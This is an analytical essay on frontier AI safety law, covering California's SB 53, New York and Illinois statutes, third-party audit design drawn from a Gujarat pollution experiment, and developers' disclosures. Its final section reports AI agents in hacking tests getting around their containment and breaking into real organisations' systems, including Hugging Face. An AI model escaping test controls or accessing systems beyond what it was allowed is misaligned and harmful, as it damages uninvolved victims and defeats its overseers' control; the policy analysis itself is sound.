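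Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

Whistleblower protections raise the chance that a developer's violations are discovered. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger, to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and share its reports with their directors every quarter. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*,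 a guide for developers' staff, write that an older California law protects every employee in the state who reports a breach of SB 53.

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the act, and only large developers have to pay them. A smaller frontier developer therefore must report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 for failing to. The maximum of $1 million applies to each violation, but the act has no rule for whether a month-long breach counts as one violation or thirty. The law on clinical trial results avoids this problem by counting the days a violation lasts.

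### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as quite similar to SB 53, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and more detailed frameworks. Illinois has also passed a law, S.B. 315. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), all three states built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

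| Law | Safety framework | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Required, on ten topics | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | Required, in more detail than in California | Within 72 hours |
| Illinois, S.B. 315 | Required | Required |

When Governor Kathy Hochul announced the New York law in December 2025, she said it carried fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Like California's fines, these amounts are trivial for OpenAI.

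### Why a developer might promise less

Before 2026 a developer that broke its own safety policy risked only its reputation. SB 53 makes the policy enforceable, which should make customers and investors more willing to believe it. The developer still chooses the tests, thresholds and safeguards, and can change them later. A firm that already follows a careful policy gains credibility at little extra cost.

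The same design gives a developer a reason to promise less. Suppose that q is the chance that a promise will later get in the way of a release, L is what keeping the promise would then cost, and p is the chance that someone proves a breach. A developer that weighs only money will keep the promise or break it, whichever is cheaper, so making the promise costs it on average

q × the lower of L and p(F + S)

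where F is the fine and S is everything else it loses if someone proves the breach.

Suppose, using invented figures, that q is 20%, L is $100 million and S is $50 million. Also suppose that the state has a 50% chance of proving a breach if the developer promises a particular safeguard at a particular test score, but a 5% chance if it promises only "appropriate safeguards".

| Fine, in $ million | Cost of the precise promise | Cost of the vague promise | Difference |
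|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1 | 0.5 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 15 | 1.5 | 13.5 |
| 200 | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 |

At SB 53's maximum fine, the precise promise is worth making only if it brings in $4.6 million more than the vague one. The developer would also break the precise promise when it required a delay, because a delay costs $100 million and a breach costs only $25.5 million on average. A fine of $200 million would make the developer keep it. But a higher fine widens the gap in expected cost between the two promises, so a state that raised the fine without setting minimum content could end up with vaguer frameworks. Customers might offset some of this by paying more for a promise they could rely on.

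Drug companies had a similar choice when they began registering trials in 2005, and they named no primary outcome in about a quarter of their new entries. In Han and colleagues' model of voluntary commitments, developers don't have the option of writing a weaker promise and still getting credit for making one.

Developers that signed the EU code have less freedom to weaken their practices. Kodama and Chen note that the code calls for independent outside evaluators for new frontier models, except those similar to models already shown to be safe. Signatories' security goals must cover at least insiders and non-state outside attackers. But the public can't read most of what signatories send to the EU's AI Office, so a customer who sees only a vague Californian framework won't know what the developer has promised the office.

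### OpenAI's ambiguous promise

The February 2026 argument over OpenAI's coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, was also the first public test of SB 53. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law and its own policy by releasing the model without the misalignment safeguards its framework required. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

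OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and also argued that the safeguards weren't needed, because GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in substitute tests and its internal experts agreed. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI couldn't rule out such autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model had led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

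OpenAI wrote the rule and then interpreted it in a report published with the model the rule was supposed to restrain. In a contract dispute, a court may resolve an ambiguity against the party that drafted the text. SB 53 doesn't instruct courts to do this, and adding such an instruction would give developers a reason to write their frameworks clearly. The act's good-faith exception might not help OpenAI, because it covers misleading statements and not a failure to follow the framework. But the state would still have to prove what the framework required, and OpenAI's wording makes that harder.

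SB 53 probably didn't cause the ambiguity, since OpenAI published that version of its framework in April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the bill. But the law may have affected how OpenAI answered its critics. In 2025 the company could have admitted a mistake and corrected it with few consequences, whereas in 2026 an admission could have become evidence in a lawsuit.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

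Anthropic issued a rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy on 24 February 2026. It had previously pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework in this way as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act doesn't require advance notice, and no official has to accept the justification. The pledge may not have been binding under the act anyway, because in December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. A developer can keep its ambitious promises out of the enforceable document, although the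 ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both documents.

No public evidence shows that SB 53 caused either OpenAI's conduct or Anthropic's change of policy. Anthropic changed its policy less than two months after the law took effect, as one would expect if it wanted to limit its legal exposure. But competition is enough to explain the change, and the new condition about a competitor's lead is direct evidence of it. Two cases in one month can show that the law allows such conduct, but not that it encourages it. A better test would compare every large developer's promises before and after January 2026 and count how many became weaker or less specific.

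### What the attorney general has done

In February the attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation of OpenAI. It hasn't announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex since.

On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over its agents' July attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let its agents break into other organisations' systems. No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated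 Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. SB 53's maximum is 400 times higher, but consumer law penalties can add up quickly because a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh. Bonta also wants a court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it operates.

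A developer that makes a false safety promise could therefore face more than SB 53's fine. The more it says publicly about its safeguards, the more a prosecutor can check against its conduct. This helps to enforce existing promises but, like liability to investors, also gives developers a reason to keep new ones vague.

### Published reasons and evidence for later rules

Supporters of SB 53 can answer that a developer at least can't weaken its framework in secret. Anyone can compare the old version with the new one and judge the stated reasons. Customers, journalists and rivals can then put pressure on the developer, much as readers of the toxic release register could when a factory's figures got worse. This works better for a dropped promise than for one that was vague from the beginning, because readers can see what was dropped. A prosecutor can also test the justification. If a developer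 said it had removed a safeguard because it didn't work, and internal records showed that the safeguard worked but delayed releases, the justification could be a misleading statement.

A broader defence is that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence for later laws. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, that legislators may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but that serious harm may come first if they wait for proof. Under SB 53, developers, which have most of the expertise, choose their own methods and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies can then check their claims. Some of the report's contributors have since joined Anthropic or the state's emergency office, and one of its advisers is now at OpenAI.

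So far the public has seen little of this evidence. The Office of Emergency Services must publish its first yearly summary of critical safety incidents by 1 January 2027, and the attorney general must produce a similar one on employees' reports. Both will be anonymous and aggregated. A legislator may learn that developers reported three incidents, but not which developers or what they had promised. Outsiders would learn little from a total of zero, because it could mean that no incidents occurred, that the narrow definition excluded them, or that developers did not report them. Singer and colleagues themselves want the state to ensure it receives enough information on serious incidents.

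Frameworks, by contrast, are already public and name their developers, so they are currently the law's most useful source of evidence. A legislator can read several, find the clearest version of a promise and require it of every developer. Regulators could also learn from a register of failed promises, but SB 53 doesn't create one.

In September 2026, Newsom ordered his agencies to propose stricter rules after AI agents had attacked other companies. Those incidents became public without any report under SB 53, so evidence produced by the law probably didn't persuade him to act, though the law did give him something to amend.

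### Minimum content and state standards

The simplest fix is for the state to specify what a framework must contain. Developers could still choose their own methods, but each would have to name the dangerous capabilities it tests for, the result that triggers a safeguard for each one, the safeguard itself, and the person who can stop a release. A developer could still choose a weak threshold, but it would have to publish it. In the invented example, this raises the chance of proving a breach without raising the fine. It would also have made the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute easier to settle, because OpenAI would have had to state beforehand how it planned to measure long-range autonomy.

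One drawback of requiring minimum content is that legislators may choose the wrong tests. As models improve, a test may also stop distinguishing safe models from dangerous ones, and a developer could keep using it because the law requires nothing better. A standards body could update the required tests faster than a legislature, though the largest developers would probably supply many of its experts.

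California's proposals go further. The Government Operations Agency wrote them with the emergency office and outside experts, and published them on 16 November 2026 as *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Newsom presented them two days later. They mainly recommend that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline standards for all AI companies, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. Independent organisations would test whether developers met those standards. A developer could still promise more than the minimum, but could no longer comply with the law by writing whatever plan it liked.

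CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several other proposals. Developers would have to:

- report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, under a wider definition of what counts
- disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development
- show that they can shut a model down in an emergency

The state would also extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, and could limit the use of AI to design AI. Covering former employees is useful because they no longer depend on the developer for a salary.

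The shorter deadline would help potential victims more than it would discourage concealment. SB 53 counts the time from when the developer discovers the incident, so a firm that monitors its models poorly can report later than one that monitors them well. The state could reduce this problem by requiring a minimum level of monitoring. The 48-hour deadline probably matters less than the definition of a reportable incident, since a developer doesn't have to report events that the definition excludes. The EU code already covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days, and calls for an analysis of the root cause.

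State officials could also order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, but the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat. This power would give California something like the severe sanction at the top of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, though officials could use it only against immediate danger, not to punish a developer for a vague framework.

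The proposals don't bind anyone until the legislature acts. They also don't appear to solve the problem of fines, since the published summaries mention no increase in the $1 million maximum.

### Why developers came to support such laws

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. Meta and OpenAI lobbied against it at first, then quietly accepted it, according to SlashGear's *How California Leads The Way Requiring AI Companies To Follow Safety*. When New York followed in December 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for its law while calling for federal legislation.

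Similar state laws are much easier to obey than conflicting ones. A developer releases the same model in every state, so it would like to write one framework and one system card. Compatible laws allow this even when one is stricter. For example, a developer that must report safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York can adopt the shorter deadline everywhere. It has a real problem only if one state requires what another forbids, or if each state requires its own tests in its own format.

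SB 53 reduces the number of rules developers must follow. It overrides any city or county law adopted since the start of 2025 on how developers manage catastrophic risk. It also lets the emergency office accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least as strict.

Developers may also back a moderate law to avoid a harsher one. Suppose a law like SB 53 costs a developer $5 million a year and a law like SB 1047 would cost it $200 million. If the moderate law reduces the chance of the harsher one from 20% to 5%, the developer's expected cost falls from $40 million to $15 million. These figures are invented, but New York shows that a moderate law can displace a harsher one. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 had fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and it prohibited releasing models that posed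 an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the bill close to SB 53, cut the fines by 90% and removed the prohibition.

Some supporters call this "reverse federalism", in which states first agree on similar rules and Congress can then adopt them for the whole country. The best outcome for a developer would be a federal law that imposed SB 53's duties and pre-empted (overrode) state laws. The developer would then have one set of rules, which it largely wrote itself, and no state could add stricter ones.

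Whether that would benefit the public depends on what the federal law forbids states to do. If it sets a minimum, California can still add the standards it proposed in November. If it sets a maximum, the gaps in SB 53 become national and only Congress can close them. In November 2025 Bonta joined a coalition of 36 state attorneys general in opposing a proposal to pre-empt state AI laws through the yearly defence bill (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. SB 53 gives way to any federal law that pre-empts it, so Congress could also remove the duties SB 53 imposes without replacing them.

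The moderate law has so far given developers in California little protection from stricter regulation. Less than a year after SB 53 took effect, Newsom was recommending a kill switch and independent testing, both ideas from the bill he had vetoed.

### Too weak, or usefully narrow

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) makes the most practical case that the law is too weak. It quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough". The group points out that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement has to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex case supports this criticism, since an advocacy group noticed the problem by reading documents that OpenAI had chosen to publish, and would have had no such documents if the same failure had involved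 an internal model.

Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored the law on ten principles, such as safety, accountability and data stewardship, and found that it aligned with them only partially or vaguely. This is a weaker objection, because a deliberately narrow law will score badly on a test of breadth.

In the American Enterprise Institute's report, John Bailey defends the narrow approach, arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Schultze made a similar complaint about pages of rules on ladder safety, and it applies more strongly to AI, where a test can become obsolete within months. A narrow law is also easier to pass. SB 1047 failed, while SB 53 passed and two other large states adopted similar laws. A narrow law also avoids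 burdening small companies, which could otherwise spend much of their budget on compliance for models that pose little danger.

These are good reasons to let developers choose their methods and to impose the heaviest duties only on the largest firms, but they don't justify leaving the promises unchecked. An inspector can find out whether a developer ran the test it promised, and what the result was, without having designed the test. The speed of change also doesn't explain why an incident usually has to injure somebody before a developer must report it, since legislators could learn with the least harm from incidents that hurt nobody.

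## Audits: who chooses and pays the auditor

In a third-party audit, a body other than the firm or its regulator checks the firm's claims. Audits could fill a gap in SB 53, because an auditor with access to internal records can find out whether a developer ran the tests it promised. But in most markets the audited firm hires and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to overlook violations. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

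### Gujarat's old system

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories that were likely to pollute heavily to send a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution control board. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the board.

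The court foresaw the conflict of interest and added safeguards. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, could audit at most 15 plants a year, and had to hand a plant over to another firm after three years. The board could revoke an auditor's certificate for inaccurate reports.

These safeguards achieved little. The average plant paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, and some paid as little as 10,000 (about $200). Taking and analysing the samples at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000 rupees, so many auditors can't have made all the measurements they reported. The board considered the audits too unreliable to use and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Industry went to court to abolish the requirement, arguing that the board never followed up on the reports, but lost.

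### Four changes to the auditor's incentives

Duflo and colleagues worked with the board on a two-year experiment that covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. **Random assignment.** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor, which the plant had to use. It could no longer look for a lenient one or dismiss one that reported bad news.
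2. **A fixed fee from a central pool.** Each audit paid 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. The money came from the researchers' funds.
3. **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
4. **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of auditors whose readings were closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

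The bonus depended on matching the re-check, so an auditor gained nothing by exaggerating a plant's pollution.

### False readings and real pollution

To measure how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also sent the engineering colleges to some plants still under it. Auditors at those plants reported 73% of readings for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, as between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, and only 7% as above it. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The researchers could compare each reported reading with a second measurement, whereas the evidence that American factories misreported their toxic releases was only statistical.

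The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some continued. Auditors still reported 39% of particulate readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and these same firms reported more pollution where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore can't be explained by better auditors. This is one of the most useful findings for AI regulation because it suggests that the terms on which auditors are hired matter more than their character.

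The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system than under the old one. The size of this effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

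The worst polluters made almost all of the cuts because they were most likely to face severe penalties. The board threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. In terms of the compliance condition, honest audits raised p, the chance of discovery, which changed behaviour where the penalty F was already severe. The experiment therefore supports using audits alongside penalties, but not as a replacement for them.

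### What the experiment cannot separate

The researchers introduced assignment, the fixed fee and the re-checks together, so nobody knows how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each one separately, and they argue that some would fail alone. If nobody checked their work, auditors could keep a higher fee without doing better audits. Re-checks would do less good if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. An assigned auditor who was paid too little would still skip the measurements.

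The accuracy bonus is a partial exception because it came a year later. When it began, reported pollution at plants under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but something else could have changed at the same time.

The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and re-checkers might eventually learn to collude. The new system did not increase participation either, as about 30% of plants submitted no audit, roughly the same as under the old rules.

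### Illinois's yearly audits

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires annual audits from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large.

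The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's result. The auditor must be competent and follow generally accepted auditing standards, but it does not need to be certified by the state.

These conditions leave the auditor's main conflict of interest in place, because the developer can hire somebody else the next year. Suppose, with invented figures, that an auditor makes a $500,000 profit on each audit. If being lenient gives it a 90% chance of being rehired each year, it can expect to do ten audits and earn $5 million. If being strict cuts that chance to 50%, it can expect to do two audits and earn $1 million. Being strict therefore costs it $4 million, even though no payment depends on an audit's result. Gujarat's old system at least made plants change auditors after three years,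 but SB 315 has no such requirement.

The auditor has a right to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read these materials on site and forbid it to take copies or notes. The auditor then reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, on any material deviations and the reasons for them, and on the developer's internal controls.

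Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. The state can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still redact trade secrets and security details, so only the auditor and the developer are sure to see the whole report. The act doesn't provide for anyone to repeat any of the auditor's work, and its fines apply to developers, not auditors.

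Another gap in the audit is that the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer reported all its critical safety incidents to the state. The audit covers the section of the act on safety frameworks, transparency reports and misleading statements, and the duty to report incidents is in a different section.

Concerns from Anthropic and others led to amendments that clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of the audit and the protection of confidential information, according to The X Radio. Lawmakers also delayed the law by a year. Developers probably would not have opened their files without some protection for trade secrets. But letting the state read the complete report in confidence would have exposed little more, because the act already exempts any unredacted version the state holds from freedom of information requests.

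### California's registered auditors

California took a different approach in two laws completed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme, and AB 1405 regulates auditors.

Under the final text on CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) page, California's Government Operations Agency must write criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. No developer has to hire one. An organization can accept payment from the developer it assesses if the fee is at market rates and doesn't depend on the result. It must not depend on the developer operationally or let the developer control its conclusions. It must report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods, funding and governance, but it doesn't have to report its findings about any developer.

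AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell audits of the controls that developers need to comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), anyone can report a registered auditor for misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. This is more supervision than Illinois has. But the agency will act mainly on complaints, and outsiders are unlikely to complain about a report they haven't seen. The law requires the auditor to give its report only to the developer.

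The rules on auditors' independence became weaker as the bill progressed. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a developer that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job with the developer only while they are taking part in the audit. It also bans interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Auditors who hope for a well-paid job with the developer can still seek one after they sign the report.

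MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, describes the two laws as a first step towards later audit requirements. That seems right, since California's November proposals would have independent organisations test every developer against state standards. The state will then need auditors it can trust, and it can write the criteria for auditors before developers start hiring them.

### The White House accord

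On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a national accord on advanced AI. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it morally binding.

An auditor's independence under such an accord would depend on the company's goodwill. If each company appoints and pays its own auditor, it can legally replace one that criticises it. No authority could demand the full report or order a re-check. A signatory would have some reason to keep commissioning audits, because abandoning them would embarrass both the company and the president. It would have less reason to choose a strict auditor, because outsiders notice a missing audit much more easily than a lenient one.

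The two state schemes resemble Gujarat's old system more than the reformed one.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | Illinois, SB 315 | California, SB 813 and AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor? | The plant | Researchers, at random | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit |
| Who pays? | The plant | A central pool | The developer | The developer |
| What does independence mean? | Certification, and a new auditor after three years | No choice of auditor and a fixed fee | No financial interest, and a fee that doesn't depend on the result | The same rule on fees, no dependence on the developer, and no job talks during the audit |
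| Who sees the full report? | The plant and the board | The plant and the board | The developer, while the state gets a redacted copy | The developer |
| Who re-checks it? | Nobody routinely | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody | Nobody routinely, though the state can investigate complaints |

### Protection from lawsuits in return for verification

California's scheme began as a bargain over liability. If someone uses a model to cause harm, the victims may sue its developer, and nobody can be sure what precautions a court will consider reasonable. A state could protect developers from some of these lawsuits if they accept outside verification.

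The policy analyst Dean Ball set out such a plan in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorise and oversee private bodies to certify developers that volunteered. In return, these developers would be protected from compensation claims when customers misused their models. This protection would add a lot to B in the compliance condition.

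SB 813 at first contained a similar offer. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, as the bill's source. The bill's effect on lawsuits shrank as legislators amended it.

| Version of SB 813 | What certification or an audit does in a lawsuit |
|---|---|
| First version on AI | Gives the developer an affirmative defence, so it escapes liability if it proves that the model was certified when the injury happened |
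| Amended version | Creates a rebuttable presumption, so the court assumes the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proves otherwise |
| Enacted version | Counts as evidence that is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

The final version of the law has no safe harbour. A developer can tell the court about its audit, as it probably could have done without the law, and the victim can reply that the audit was poor. The office of Senator McNerney, the law's author, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework". Developers may still buy audits to reassure customers or to prepare for stricter laws, but the law no longer offers the main reward for joining.

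One argument for the original bargain is that a verifier can demand changes before a model is released and update its tests as models improve. A court considers a developer's precautions only after somebody has been hurt, often years later, and judges and juries may not understand the technology. Certification would also tell a careful developer in advance what it has to do. Because joining is voluntary, a state could offer the bargain without first overcoming opposition to mandatory rules.

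The main objection is that victims would bear the loss if the verifier was wrong. Under the first version of SB 813, someone hurt by a certified model could have lost the case even if the developer had been careless. The amended version would have let the victim argue that the developer was careless, but most of the evidence would have been in the developer's files.

Protection from lawsuits also increases demand for lenient verifiers. Suppose certification saves a developer $50 million in expected legal costs, and a strict verifier has a 60% chance of certifying its model while a lenient one has a 95% chance. The developer would then pay up to $17.5 million more for the lenient verifier, or up to $35 million more if certification saved twice as much. If verifiers compete for customers, the strict ones may lose business until they relax their standards, as happened in Gujarat, where both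 the price and quality of audits fell.

A government could limit this by withdrawing the licence of a verifier that overlooks violations. Gujarat's board had this power over its auditors, but it needed re-checks to know when to use it. The wording that California enacted has an advantage here because it makes an audit only one piece of evidence. A court can ask how thorough the audit was, so a lenient audit is worth less to the developer than a strict one.

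Illinois requires audits without offering this protection. SB 315 gives private citizens no right to sue over violations of the act, but leaves their rights under other laws intact. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI had endorsed what the three states' laws have in common. That endorsement doesn't necessarily extend to the audits, which only Illinois requires.

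### Bounties and vigilant incentives

If developers shouldn't pay verifiers, the government could pay verifiers for each fault they find. Bova, Di Stefano and Han examine this idea in *Both Eyes Open* (2023), which models a market where AI companies buy oversight from private regulators. They call such payments "bounty incentives" and warn that the payments could fail because companies will adjust their behaviour to how closely a regulator checks them.

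A simplified example with invented figures shows why. Suppose a thorough check costs a private regulator $1 million more than a lax one, and a lax check catches 20% of careless developers. Developers learn which kind of regulator they have, and are careful only if it is thorough. The thorough regulator then earns no bounty, because its checks have made developers careful and there are no faults to find.

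Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays the private regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have caught. If the payment is $2 million under both schemes, the regulators earn the following amounts after the extra cost of thoroughness.

| Payment scheme | Thorough regulator, $ million | Lax regulator, $ million |
|---|---|---|
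| Bounty for each careless developer caught | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Vigilant, if the government learns of every miss | 2 − 1 = 1 | 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 |
| Vigilant, if it learns of half the misses | 2 − 1 = 1 | 2 − (0.8 × 0.5 × 2) = 1.2 |

Only the bounty scheme directly rewards finding faults, yet the lax regulator earns more from it than the thorough one does. Under the vigilant scheme, the thorough regulator earns more, provided that the government learns of enough of the missed faults, which in this example means more than 62.5% of them. If the government re-checked too little to learn of that many, it would need a penalty larger than the lost payment, such as a ban from future work.

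Gujarat's accuracy bonus was closer to the vigilant scheme than to a bounty, because an auditor could earn the top rate by correctly reporting that a plant was clean. None of the American schemes uses either kind of payment.

### Adapting the Gujarat design

A state could copy much of the experiment without building a large inspectorate. SB 315 already makes large developers pay part of the cost of administering the act. Illinois could collect audit fees in the same way, put them in a central pool and assign an auditor to each developer. Developers would still pay for the audits but would no longer choose their auditors.

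Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and some of them may also do other work for the developers. Each new auditor needs time to understand a developer's systems and adds a security risk by seeing confidential material. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where getting to know a client is expensive. A state could, for example, assign an auditor for three years and guarantee its fee for that period.

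They also accept that an auditor may value its reputation more in a market with only a few large firms, and so do better work even when clients choose it. But they note that this hasn't been enough to keep reporting reliable in American finance. One study they cite compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the rated companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the rated company seemed to have more business at stake.

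Some parts of an AI audit should be easy to re-check. A factory's emissions change from day to day, but a second team can repeat a test on the same version of a model if the developer has kept it. A public body could repeat a random fifth of the tests and compare its results with the auditor's.

Other parts of an audit involve no measurement that a second auditor could repeat. Under SB 315, the auditor judges whether a developer "substantially complied" with its duties, including those in the framework it wrote for itself. Gujarat's auditors measured pollution against a numerical legal limit, but two honest auditors could disagree about whether a developer had kept a vague promise. Re-checks would therefore work better if the state also set minimum content for frameworks.

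## The AI agent break-ins of 2026: who disclosed, and when

In the summer of 2026, several developers learned that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers. The audit schemes in Illinois and California had not yet started, and SB 53 did not require the developers to report the break-ins. What each developer disclosed, and how quickly, is therefore some of the best evidence on whether these companies volunteer bad news.

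Most of the break-ins happened during tests of how well a model can hack. In these tests, the model attacks a practice target on machines that should have no internet connection. In tests built by an outside company, Irregular, an error left the machines online. In OpenAI's own tests, the models got around the controls. The models then entered real systems whose owners had nothing to do with the tests.

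### Six disclosures

| Developer and target | Event | Developer knew | Told the victim or government | Public learned | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (OpenAI's part in it) | Hugging Face |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | June | By 10 September | 10 September | By 6 October | OpenAI, to the government |
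| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, a fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |
| Meta, one company | Not stated | Late July | Not stated | 5 August | The press |
| Google, three companies | May | Late July | Not stated | 18 September | The press |

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into its servers. The company had reported the attack to the police but didn't know whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to OpenAI's later technical report, an alarm on 19 July led its staff to files containing Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of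 those credentials because the attacker had taken them. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its models' likely role on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

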